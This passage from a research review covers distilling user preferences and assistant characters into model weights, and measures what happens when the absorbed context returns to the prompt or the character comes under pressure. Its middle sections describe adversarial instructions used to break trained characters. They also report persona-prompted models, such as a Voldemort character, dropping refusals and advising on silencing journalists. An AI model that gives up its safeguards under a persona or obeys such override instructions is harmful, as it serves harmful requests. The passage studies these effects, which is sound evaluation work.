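loss = Σ KL( p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

summed over positions, with the second distribution held fixed during each update. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that adjusting the sampled tokens by their advantages has the same effect on average as minimising this loss. Either way, the model needs only one more pass over an answer it has already written.

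They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve the user. Let r(x,y) be how much she values an answer. If she chooses her next message according to how much she values the outcome, and the model takes account of that message by Bayes' rule, the average log-ratio for a whole answer is

r(x,y) − log Z(x,y)

where Z is a normalising term. But Z depends on the answer too, so a better answer doesn't necessarily have a higher log-ratio. If she would value the outcome equally whatever she said next, the two terms cancel and the log-ratio is zero, however good the answer. The experiments are a stronger argument for SDPO than this result.

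When a user's next message has nothing to do with the answer, the method barely changes the weights. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4, and the advantages for the words in the email are all close to zero. When the user instead asks for a formal rewrite, words like "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write more formally the next time this user needs a work email. That would be wrong if the user wanted only this email to be formal, perhaps because it was going to her manager. A single message often doesn't show whether a preference applies beyond the current request, and the advantages are the same in either case.

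### Fifty replies from a simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated user who wants concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters summarised posts without ever receiving the user's profile. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the profile in its prompt, played the user and reacted to the summaries.

The larger model also acted as the judge. It chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so these results came after about three and twelve updates to the weights. The researchers tested the models on 256 requests outside the training data and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

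They also compared the trained model, given no style description, with an untrained one that had the full description in its prompt. The trained model did as well or better, which corresponds to a retained share of about 100% or more. They suggest interaction may convey preferences that are hard to put in a prompt. But this user was simulated from a short profile, so her replies had nothing to convey beyond that profile. Repeated training may instead have made the model apply the style more strongly or consistently than a single instruction did.

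The method also worked for other combinations of preferences, including detailed, professional and expert-level answers. Since these conflict with the first user's preferences, general improvement can't explain both results. In another run, the user's preference switched after 250 interactions from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones, and the model quickly changed its style to match. So a preference learned from replies can be reversed if training continues and the user objects. The test doesn't show whether the first preference left any trace in the weights.

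A further experiment introduced three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each. The simulated user disliked emojis, disliked filler such as "Good question", and wanted short answers with little formatting. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge here, because the Qwen models were too unreliable in these roles. The model could satisfy all three preferences by leaving something out, so practising one may have reinforced the others. Preferences that conflict, such as short answers and plenty of examples, would be a harder test.

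These results show that a few hundred reactions can put a style into the weights, but a model would probably learn more slowly from real users. The simulated user was told to comment only on whether the answer fitted her profile, so every reply was relevant feedback. One collection of real ChatGPT conversations, selected for signs of feedback such as corrections or complaints, keeps only about 3% of a larger set. If one person's conversations were similar, collecting 50 useful replies could take hundreds of conversations, perhaps more than a thousand. Each experiment also used the same model as both the user and the judge, a weakness it shares with Shen and colleagues' test.

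Kleine Buening and colleagues did train on about 14,000 of those real conversations, but they pooled all the users' data. The smaller Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 37.9 to 46.1. Training it instead to imitate the logged answers lowered the score to 18.9, partly because users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Real replies are therefore useful for training, but pooling them mainly teaches a model what its users have in common. To study individual preferences, the researchers trained a separate model for each simulated user. They didn't test whether one set of weights could serve users with conflicting preferences.

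None of their tests, including those in the appendices, puts the profile back into the trained model's prompt, so we don't know whether the model would then overshoot. The prompted model in their comparison had not been trained this way.

### Behaviour the student never produces

On-policy training can only strengthen what the student already does at least occasionally. Brevity is therefore easy to train, since any model's answers vary in length, but a made-up name is much harder. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself EdgeRunner AI, after the company they work for. This name is part of an assistant's character, not a user's preference, but teaching a model to call a user by an unusual nickname would present the same difficulty.

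The teacher's prompt included a paragraph stating the new identity. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student never used the name when asked who it was. It had almost no chance of writing the name in practice answers, and the reversed divergence gives almost no weight to a token that the student assigns a near-zero probability, even if the teacher assigns it a high one.

Lazaridis and colleagues solved this by adding the paragraph to the student's prompt for half of its practice answers and deleting it before computing the loss. This trained the student to make those answers more probable without the paragraph. Every version trained this way learned the name, and the best checkpoints used it in 52% to 67% of answers to identity questions. These figures somewhat favour the method because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. Several of the experiments also used only one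 run.

To find the tokens that carried the identity, the researchers then measured how much the paragraph raised or lowered the probability of each token, which is the same log-ratio as SDPO's advantage. Training only on tokens that the paragraph made more probable produced the name in 50% of answers, while training only on tokens that it made less probable, or barely affected, never did.

In mathematics, where the teacher's context was a worked solution to the problem, the same filter reduced accuracy on competition problems from 53% to 39% at best. The tokens that the solution made more probable often gave away the answer, which didn't help with other problems. User feedback can have the same flaw. If a user replies "I meant Paris, Texas", the words that become more probable matter only to that request, so training on them would teach the model nothing about the user's preferences.

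To check whether the identity appeared outside identity questions, Lazaridis and colleagues designed a second test that added 12 ordinary prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, to the 12 identity prompts. Models used the name in 50% to 69% of answers on this test, about as often as on the first. It is unclear whether these rates cover all 24 prompts, because the caption to one of the paper's figures describes its results as covering only the identity prompts in the second test. If the rates are also limited to those prompts, they don't measure how often the name appeared in answers to ordinary questions. If they cover all 24, the model with the highest rate used the name in at least 38% of its answers to ordinary questions, which would be a fault. A model should mention its identity only when asked, whereas a preference for short answers should affect nearly every reply. A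 test for spread therefore has to specify where the trait belongs and report those cases separately.

### Training a character without its description

Sometimes the prompted teacher isn't worth copying. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant character called the Accountable Professional, who asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises and changes its mind only for good evidence. Adding this description to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved its results on six tests and worsened them on six others. For example, the model asked for clarification in 82% of the cases that needed it, up from 71%, but when it already had enough information, it answered directly in only 54% of cases, down from 73%. Distilling the prompt would probably have transferred both the gains and the losses.

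R²A trains the character in two stages. The first is supervised training on examples that explain who the character is, when each of its principles applies, and how it handles complete tasks. The second removes the character's description from the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right course of action and carrying it out well. The model has to work out the right action from the task, without a label.

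The resulting model, without the description in its prompt, did better than the untrained model on ten of the twelve tests. It did better than the prompted model on nine, tied on one and did worse on two. It asked for clarification in 85% of the cases that needed it and answered directly in 77% of those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues also tried 165 versions of the prompt that varied in how strongly they told the model to intervene. None matched the trained model's balance between intervening when necessary and otherwise continuing with the task.

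This is good evidence that a trained model, without the prompt, can behave in ways that prompting didn't produce. It is weaker evidence that the model absorbed a character, because the second stage rewarded the same kinds of behaviour that the tests measured, and might have improved them with any character description, or with none. Skipping the first stage did make the results worse on ten of the twelve tests. In the most extreme case, the model answered directly 99.9% of the time when it should have, but never asked for clarification. However, the first stage also included complete solutions written by a larger model, so the character description may not explain the whole difference.

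A smaller experiment tested the effect of the description alone by training only on the examples about who the character is and when its principles apply. The model became 4.9 percentage points more likely to answer when it had enough information, but 8.0 points less likely to ask when it didn't. The training had made it more inclined to answer whether or not it had enough information. Training on a description of our user could fail in a similar way if the model learned to shorten every answer, including the one about her tax return, even if that is the one case where she needs the details.

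## What happens when absorbed context is put back in the prompt

If engineers distil our user's profile into an adapter but leave the product's memory feature running, the model gets her preference from both the adapter's weights and the prompt on every request. The return test measures the effect of this duplication by comparing the trained model's answers to the same requests with and without the context.

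In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put absorbed context back in the prompt for 14 combinations of model and task, and this hurt performance in eight of them. The contexts were task instructions and hints, not user profiles. They trained the models with the on-policy distillation of Ye and colleagues, in which a student model answers without the context and learns from a teacher model that has it.

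### Why training can spoil the answers with context

The distillation loss doesn't constrain q(y|x,c), the student's distribution over answers with the context in its prompt. But q(y|x,c) comes from the same weights as q(y|x), the distribution without the context, so training that changes one also changes the other.

Putting the profile back in the prompt after training could make the model overshoot the user's preference. In the invented example from the start, the untrained model gives short answers 50% of the time without the profile and 90% with it, so the profile raises the odds of a short answer from 1:1 to 9:1. Training raises the odds without the profile to 9:1. If the profile still multiplies the odds by nine, restoring it raises them to 81:1, and 98.8% of answers are short. The user might not mind that, but applying the preference twice could also shrink a two-sentence answer to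 a single word. Training without the profile in the prompt could instead make the model worse at using it.

Wang and colleagues don't establish which of these happened in their models. An earlier version of their paper reports that restoring the prompt made answers noticeably longer in seven of eight question-answering settings, by up to 39.5%. One prompt asked for a rationale citing medical principles, so a doubled effect is plausible, but it also asked for concise answers.

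### Context harm and both-view success

Comparing average scores can hide a good deal, because context may spoil some answers and rescue others. Context harm is the share of answers correct without the context that become wrong once it is back. Both-view success is the share of requests that the model gets right both ways:

context harm = P(wrong with c | correct without c)

both-view success = accuracy without c × (1 − context harm)

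A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, for example, was tested on 500 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection. After distillation, it got 74.8% right without its system prompt, or about 374 questions. When the prompt was restored, it got about 59 of those wrong (a context harm of 15.7%), leaving 63.1% of all the questions correct both with and without the prompt (the both-view success). It got only about 11 other questions right with the prompt, so its accuracy fell to 65.3%.

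### Three outcomes in fourteen settings

Besides the medical questions, Wang and colleagues used a safety task, in which the model classifies posts as harmful or not, and competition-style mathematics. They also used two games with a limit of five moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. The context was a system prompt for the question-answering tasks and a list of tips for the games and the mathematics. In two game settings, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was the teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

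Each pair of scores shows the percentage of correct answers or games won, first without the context and then with it. The scores after distillation are averages over the last three saved versions of each model.

| Restored context | Task and student | Untrained | Distilled | Context harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts | Medical, Llama 8B | 65.8 → 79.2 | 77.1 → 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Hurts | Medical, Llama 3B | 60.0 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 65.3 | 15.7 |
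| Hurts | Safety, Llama 8B | 74.1 → 77.5 | 75.3 → 74.2 | 7.5 |
| Hurts | Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 75.7 | 73.3 → 72.2 | 7.4 |
| Hurts | Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 5.5 → 43.0 | 51.8 → 40.6 | 22.1 |
| Hurts | Sokoban, Qwen3 1.7B (4B teacher) | 27.3 → 27.3 | 51.0 → 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Hurts | FrozenLake, Qwen3 4B | 65.6 → 75.8 | 63.8 → 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Hurts | Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.6 → 63.4 | 61.7 → 61.6 | 15.9 |
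| Still helps | Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 → 61.4 | 58.9 → 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Still helps | Safety, Llama 3B | 60.8 → 74.1 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Still helps | FrozenLake, Qwen3 1.7B (4B teacher) | 0.0 → 10.9 | 73.4 → 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Still helps | Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 75.8 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 78.4 | 7.1 |
| Little difference | Medical, Qwen3 8B | 71.2 → 71.4 | 69.3 → 70.4 | 3.7 |
| Little difference | Safety, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 → 79.9 | 78.5 → 78.2 | 5.5 |

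Some of the eight harmful cases are more convincing than others. In four of them, the score dropped by 9.5 to 18.2 points when the context returned. In the two safety cases it dropped by 1.1 points, which is five or six questions out of 498. For the larger Llama on medical questions, the prompt made about 42 right answers wrong and about 31 wrong answers right, a difference that could be due to chance. In mathematics the two numbers were almost equal, so that setting counts as harmful only because of its high harm rate. Each setting had only one training run, so another random seed might change how some of the borderline cases are classified.

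A harm rate also needs a baseline. In the games and in mathematics, the models chose tokens partly at random, so a model could win a game once and lose it the next time with the same prompt. Running the no-context test twice would show how often that happens. The question-answering models always took the most probable token, but almost any change to a prompt will flip a few answers. The paper's tables give no harm rate for the untrained models, so a rate of 7% is weak evidence that distillation caused harm.

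A more telling comparison is between the scores with context before and after training. With its prompt, the smaller Llama scored 73.2 on the medical questions before distillation and 65.3 afterwards, while the Qwen model playing FrozenLake fell from 75.8 to 52.6. The prompts hadn't changed, so these models had become worse at using them.

In Sokoban, the context itself may have contributed, because one of the tips gave a sequence of moves for a particular board. Bad advice can barely hurt an untrained model that wins 5.5% of its games, but a model that has learned the rules might follow this tip on the wrong board and lose games it would otherwise win. An outdated line in a user's profile could make a personalised model's responses worse in the same way.

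Agreement between the two conditions can also mean very little when the prompt contains nothing to absorb. For Qwen3 8B, the prompt on medical questions was only "You are a helpful assistant," which barely affected the model before or after training.

### A high retained share and a failed return test

For the two Llama models on medical questions, the retained share is

8 billion parameters: (77.1 − 65.8) / (79.2 − 65.8) = 11.3 / 13.4 ≈ 84%

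3 billion parameters: (74.8 − 60.0) / (73.2 − 60.0) = 14.8 / 13.2 ≈ 112%

By this measure, the smaller model absorbed its prompt completely and the larger one didn't. But when the prompt was put back, the smaller model lost 9.5 points and the larger one lost 2.1. Qwen2.5 had a share of 75% and still gained 4.9 points with its prompt.

These results are compatible because the retained share leaves out the trained model's score with the context.

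A second reason is that a gain measured without the context in the prompt may not come from the context's content. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 8B on mathematics. When the teacher's prompt contained the correct solution to each problem, on-policy distillation raised the student's average score on three competitions by 10.6 points. Solutions to other problems, and even wrong solutions, also produced substantial gains.

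Some generic instructions worked even better. Distilling an instruction to reason briefly raised the score by 17.5 points, and one to commit to a single approach raised it by 16.9. An instruction to question every step added only 1.7. The first two instructions made the teacher much less uncertain about its next token, which Hao and colleagues think may explain part of the gain. The smaller Llama's 112% may include similar improvements. If so, the model learned to do better on the exam without absorbing all of the prompt, and there is less reason to expect the prompt to be redundant when it is put back.

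### No-Context Anchoring

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing comparison to the loss. They call it No-Context Anchoring:

loss = KL( q(y|x) ‖ p(y|x,c) ) + β · KL( q̄(y|x) ‖ q(y|x,c) )

The first term is ordinary on-policy distillation. The second penalises the student if its answers with the context differ from its answers without it. The bar over q means the training program treats the answers without context as a fixed target for this term and so corrects only the answers with context. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.5 in most settings. The second term reuses answers the student has already written, so it adds one extra pass through the model at each step.

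In the overshooting example, the student gives short answers 90% of the time without the profile and 98.8% with it. The second divergence is then

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.988) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.012) ≈ 0.13

and reducing it pulls the second percentage back towards the first. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far any behaviour can still change. For a given request,

|rate of a behaviour with c − rate without c| ≤ √(KL/2)

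where KL is the divergence between whole answers. A divergence of 0.13 allows a change of at most 25 percentage points (the actual change here is about 9), and one of 0.002 allows about 3. The limit applies to brevity, correctness or anything else one can read off an answer. But the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of only 0.001 per token comes to 0.2 over 200 tokens, which allows a change of 32 points, so long answers need a much closer match at each step.

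This may be why larger students did worse in one experiment. With the same 8-billion-parameter teacher, context harm on the safety task rose with student size, and average answer length rose from 80 to 97 tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that small differences accumulate over longer answers but haven't tested the idea.

Anchoring reduced context harm in 12 of the 14 settings, by an average of just over 7 points across all 14. Most of that average came from a few large reductions, and in half of the settings harm fell by less than 4 points or not at all. For the smaller Llama on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy rose from 65.3 to 75.3 with the prompt but hardly changed without it. For the smaller Qwen model in Sokoban, harm fell from 35.7% to 2.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model playing FrozenLake also improved, but with the tips it still won only 65.4% of games,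 compared with the 75.8% it had won before any training.

The results depend on how the second term is set up. Using the larger Llama on medical questions, Wang and colleagues trained the model's answers with context to match the teacher directly, and accuracy with the prompt dropped sharply to about 66% at the tenth step before slowly recovering. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the second term eventually gave worse results than no anchoring. Most of the benefit disappeared when they let the second term also adjust the model's answers without context.

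In one setting anchoring clearly backfired. After ordinary distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter student playing FrozenLake won 73.4% of games without the tips and 86.5% with them. With anchoring it won 74.5% and 70.1%, and context harm rose from 5.6% to 13.3%. The second term had pulled the better answers, given with the tips, towards the worse ones, given without them. Harm also rose in mathematics for Qwen3 8B, but only from 7.1% to 7.5%. Earlier in the FrozenLake run, ordinary distillation had shown harm of about 70% after 20 to 30 steps, before the student learned to combine the tips with what it already knew, so stopping the experiment then would have favoured anchoring.

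Anchoring makes sense only if the context adds nothing to what the model has already absorbed. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the strength of the anchoring to how much the model has absorbed. A user profile will often contain new information, since people move house, change jobs and give up meat, and a model anchored too firmly might learn to disregard it.

### Similar hidden states

Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 16 Sokoban games. They had the model write an answer without the tips, then ran that same answer through the model with and without the tips. At each layer, they compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token on the way to its prediction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction.

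In the untrained model, the hidden states with and without the tips increasingly differed from the middle layers onwards. Distillation reduced this difference, and anchoring almost eliminated it, with a similarity above about 0.997 at every layer. The tips therefore had little effect on how the anchored model processed those answers. A model that had learned to ignore the tips would give the same result, so the similarity is evidence of absorption only when combined with the anchored model's higher win rate without the tips.

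The two goals also conflicted somewhat. In the anchored model, weight changes that would improve the distillation term tended to make the anchoring term slightly worse, and vice versa. This analysis covers one model and one game, but it suggests that better distillation does not automatically make the two conditions agree.

### Putting a user's history back

*TSUBASA* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of putting absorbed personal data back in the prompt. It distils a person's full conversation history into a student model's weights, then tests the student with and without three short memories retrieved for each question. The answers are scored by word overlap with the correct ones.

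| Model | Untrained, with memories | Distilled, without memories | Distilled, with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.17 | 12.26 | 32.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.77 | 11.99 | 34.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 34.83 | 14.71 | 37.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.00 | 14.81 | 32.75 |

Restoring the memories to the prompt more than doubled every score, so absorption was far from complete. Training made the three smaller models slightly better at using the memories and the largest slightly worse. But the questions were mostly about facts, such as what somebody did and when, and adapters tend to retain facts less well than style. The researchers also restored only part of what they had distilled, because the memories were extracts from the history.

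An adapter can improve a model's score when the text is back in the prompt even if its weights don't hold the text's content. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, then asked questions with the article in the prompt. An adapter trained on a different article achieved 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter did. When the researchers removed the article and had the model fill in missing facts, the wrong adapter achieved only 2% of the right one's improvement. Most of the improvement with the article present therefore came from a general skill at extracting answers from text. Tests that put a user's context back in the prompt need another user's adapter as a control.

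### A return test for user profiles

An experimenter could start with Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated users, some of whom want opposite styles, and distil each user's profile into one adapter with anchoring and another without, repeating both with several random seeds. Another adapter, distilled on the same requests from a profile unrelated to style, would show how much the training alone improves answers.

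Each adapter would then answer new requests under five conditions: no profile, the user's own profile, the same profile reworded, neutral text of the same length, and the opposite user's profile. The untrained model needs the same five tests, because a profile can hurt performance even without distillation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for instance, reports that putting raw profiles in the prompt made reward models, which score other models' answers, less accurate.

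Unlike the correctness of an exam answer, a preference for brevity is a matter of degree, so if the judge favours the shorter answer, answers that are too short will count as successes. For our user, the experimenter could instead take the range of lengths among replies she liked, say 30 to 80 words for everyday questions, and count anything outside it as a failure. Context harm would then be the share of answers within the range that fall outside it when her profile is put back in the prompt. Repeating the condition without a profile would show how many answers do so by chance.

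An adapter that has absorbed a user's preference should do well without her profile in the prompt, and adding the profile should change its answers no more than adding the neutral text does. An adapter that ignores all profiles could also pass this test, so the opposite user's profile is used to detect that. Anchoring makes this a real risk because it trains the model to answer as if the user's own profile were absent, and the model might also learn to ignore profiles with different preferences.

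## Whether a trained-in character holds under pressure, in long chats and in new formats

Engineers can foresee that a user's profile might be put back in the prompt, but they can't foresee everything else the user will put there. A model that has learned our user's preference for short, informal answers will also have to handle requests that contradict it, conversations that last for hours, and jobs such as writing an email halfway through a longer task. The best experiments on these conditions tested assistant characters, not user preferences. Their methods transfer well to preferences, because sarcasm and brevity are both styles that either a system prompt or training can produce. Their standard of success is less suitable, because a company may want its assistant's character to survive a user's attempts to break it, but a user is entitled to suspend her own preference, and the model should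 give her a long answer when she asks for one.

### Telling a character to stop

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 characters to three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The characters included a sarcastic assistant, a nonchalant one and a malicious one. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

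The first stage of training is a form of context distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers requests with the statements in its system prompt, the small model answers the same requests without them, and DPO trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own. In the second stage, called introspection, the distilled model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains on them. In both stages, the statements are absent from the prompt during training. One example suggests what the second stage adds. When asked for a haiku, the Llama model with the humorous character wrote about snow both before training and after distillation. It wrote that its thoughts were popcorn only after introspection.

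The researchers compared this full training with distillation alone, with a system prompt, and with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations as it writes. Each version answered 500 ordinary prompts, then answered them again with each of eight added instructions meant to break the character. One instruction told the model to ignore any notions of role-play, and another told it to try "VERY HARD" to respond neutrally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer.

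System prompts were brittle, and the prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the models, and full training did better than distillation alone.

A second test put pressure on the character without any instruction. The untrained model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table shows the classifier's F1 score. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

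| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

So a distilled character can give way just because the conversation already contains an answer in another style. Qwen scored lowest in both rows. This fits a remark in Interconnects, co-author Nathan Lambert's newsletter, that Qwen has a more rigid built-in personality than Llama or Gemma and is harder to edit.

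The eight instructions in the first test ask for different things. "Respond in the way you would normally" tells a prompted model to drop its character, but a model whose normal manner is now sarcastic can obey by being sarcastic. Instructions like this test whether the character has become the default, which is close to what absorption means. Others explicitly ask for a neutral tone, so a model that stays sarcastic is disobeying them. Maiya and colleagues average over all eight, so their result mixes evidence that the character is deeply trained in with evidence that the model ignores instructions.

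A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, also compared how coherent the answers were. It preferred full training to prompting in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. It had also written the answers used for distillation, so it may have favoured a style like its own.

### Identity and values measured separately

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, reached a different view of prompting. They give separate scores, each from 0 to 1, for how firmly a model holds an identity and how far its values shift. The identity score uses prompts such as one asking the model to drop any character and say who it really is. The value score rises mainly when the model stops refusing harmful requests or gives malicious answers to open questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

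| Source of the character | Identity depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduce themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists, the version with examples refuses and the other three give advice. An introduction is poor evidence of how a model will behave, as were the character interviews in *ANIMASK*. GPT-4.1 can also adopt the identity of Marie Curie deeply with almost no value drift, because the value drift score counts only movement towards harm. A comparable test for our user would measure brevity instead.

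The system prompt scored at least as high as plain fine-tuning on every identity measure, for both Stalin and Voldemort, although fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of value drift. Four wordings that told GPT-4.1 to stay in character gave identity scores between 0.91 and 0.99, and a second judge model gave the same ranking of the four methods. But when the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", identity depth was 0.85 and value drift dropped to 0.18, so most of the change in values came from the instruction to answer in character. Similarly, a line stating that the user likes short answers may affect the model's answers much less than the same line with an instruction to apply it.

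The wording of the test questions mattered at least as much. One item that feeds the value score checks whether Voldemort explains away knowledge he couldn't have, such as modern programming. The rate was 0.94 with leading questions and 0.55 with open ones. On another question, the tag-activated version fell from 0.80 to zero. Berczi and colleagues use the open wording for their main results, so these drops don't undermine the table, but they show that leading questions can easily make a character seem deeper than it is.

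### Why prompting won one comparison and lost the other

A reader of *Personascope* doubted that a short prompt could shape a model as deeply as fine-tuning, since Maiya and colleagues had found that fine-tuning did much better than prompting on adversarial prompts. The reader asked whether big models are simply better at following system prompts.

Model size probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4.1 is almost certainly far larger than the models Maiya and colleagues trained, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached an identity score of 0.96 from the Voldemort prompt alone. But Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so they could not check whether the ranking reverses in a small model. How a company has trained its model evidently matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored just 0.35 with the same prompt, and refusals explain little of that low score. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026)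 reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers respond less to character prompts than models trained by imitation or distillation. In *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a prompt to be Claude gave the Chinese model GLM a distinct second character but left Kimi's style unchanged.

The two groups also meant different things by fine-tuning. The tag-activated Voldemort learned from harmless facts about the character, and the plain version was probably similar. Maiya and colleagues trained each model on roughly 14 million tokens that showed the character's manner, and during distillation they used the model's default answers as examples of what to avoid. Teaching a model Voldemort's biography changes how it answers much less than this training does. Consistent with this, *when role playing do models believe what they say* uses truth probes and finds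 a larger internal shift after open character training than after ordinary fine-tuning on a character.

The prompts also differed. The Voldemort prompt ordered GPT-4.1 to answer all subsequent questions in character, including any request to step out of character. The system prompt in the other study described the assistant's traits and goals but contained no such order, so the assistant followed an instruction to stop more readily. GPT-4.1's training data also contained a great deal about Voldemort. As with the name "Serena Williams" in *WikiPersonas*, a short prompt can retrieve what the weights already hold, but no model's weights hold much about our user.

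The two results are compatible. Berczi and colleagues show that a strong model with a firm prompt can maintain a famous identity when challenged, and Maiya and colleagues show that thorough training beats a softer prompt on small models. To settle the matter, someone would have to apply the full character training to a large model and test it with both studies' questions. A large assistant with a clear instruction to be brief may well resist a challenge as well as one with an adapter, at least early in a conversation.

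### A hundred rounds of conversation

Prompts have more trouble with long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and ran each conversation for 102 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning four days in Lyon, in others. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added the same test questions at each one, so that only the preceding conversation differed.

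The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and generally faster when the user brought tasks. Their personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a character, rather than becoming erratic. Lestat answered a question about inflicting pain at the start but refused it after 102 rounds. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished answers with a character from answers without one. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it. The character description was still in the prompt, since no conversation came close to filling a model's context window.

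One proposed explanation is that the accumulating conversation dilutes the description's effect. Few users will see the full fading, since 102 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection. But it may start early. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds.

Preferences in the prompt fade in a similar way. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed users' preferences less well as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Scores fell further when the length stayed at 142,000 but unrelated sessions were moved between the preference and the question, so the distance between them matters as well as the total length. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that three models told to be cold all became warmer over 100 turns.

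Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested no fine-tuned characters, so their results don't show whether training solves this problem. The closest comparison is *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated speakers in civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. Fine-tuning reduced the average drift from 0.128 to 0.080, but it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

Two other papers trained models to make better use of text in the prompt, which a model that had absorbed the preferences would not need. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept simulated people consistent with their descriptions for up to 60 utterances, using reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the description. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chats with up to ten turns between a user stating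 a preference and asking a question. The model then followed preferences better on new topics and in longer chats.

The default assistant is a trained-in character that many people have talked to at length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model's internal activations to track how assistant-like it remained while GPT-5 played the user. The model stayed close to its usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed philosophy and AI self-awareness. Evidently, training a character into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will remain stable. If our user talks to her assistant about a miserable week of night shifts, the style of its answers may change whether her preference is stored in the weights or the prompt.

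### Emails written by an agent

Maiya and colleagues trained their characters only on chat, and the characters weaken outside it. In an independent replication with ten of the released characters, the classifier's F1 scores on the original chat test were 0.86 to 0.94, close to those first reported. The same models were then tested as agents, with a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task that ended in sending an email. When the classifier read only the body of the email, its F1 scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Scores were 0.18 to 0.26 for models trained with distillation alone and near chance for untrained models, so training still had an effect, but the character was much harder to recognise.

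The classifier may account for some of that drop, because it was trained on chat answers, not emails. The kind of text may also account for some, since a sarcastic assistant might reasonably write a plain business email even in a chat. The replication didn't have the models write the same emails in ordinary chat, which would have separated the effect of the agent setting from the effect of writing an email.

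Training can tie a character to a format much more tightly than this. With the same weights, the tag-activated Voldemort scored 0.59 for identity when a pair of tags surrounded the request and almost zero without them. Chat models have a similar marker in every conversation, the template that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests for dependence on this template by replacing it with five plain exchanges between a "User" and an "Assistant", without changing the weights. A preference that disappears under this change is in the weights in some sense, but it depends on a cue that the engineers may not know they trained the model to rely on.

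### Four tests for a user's preference

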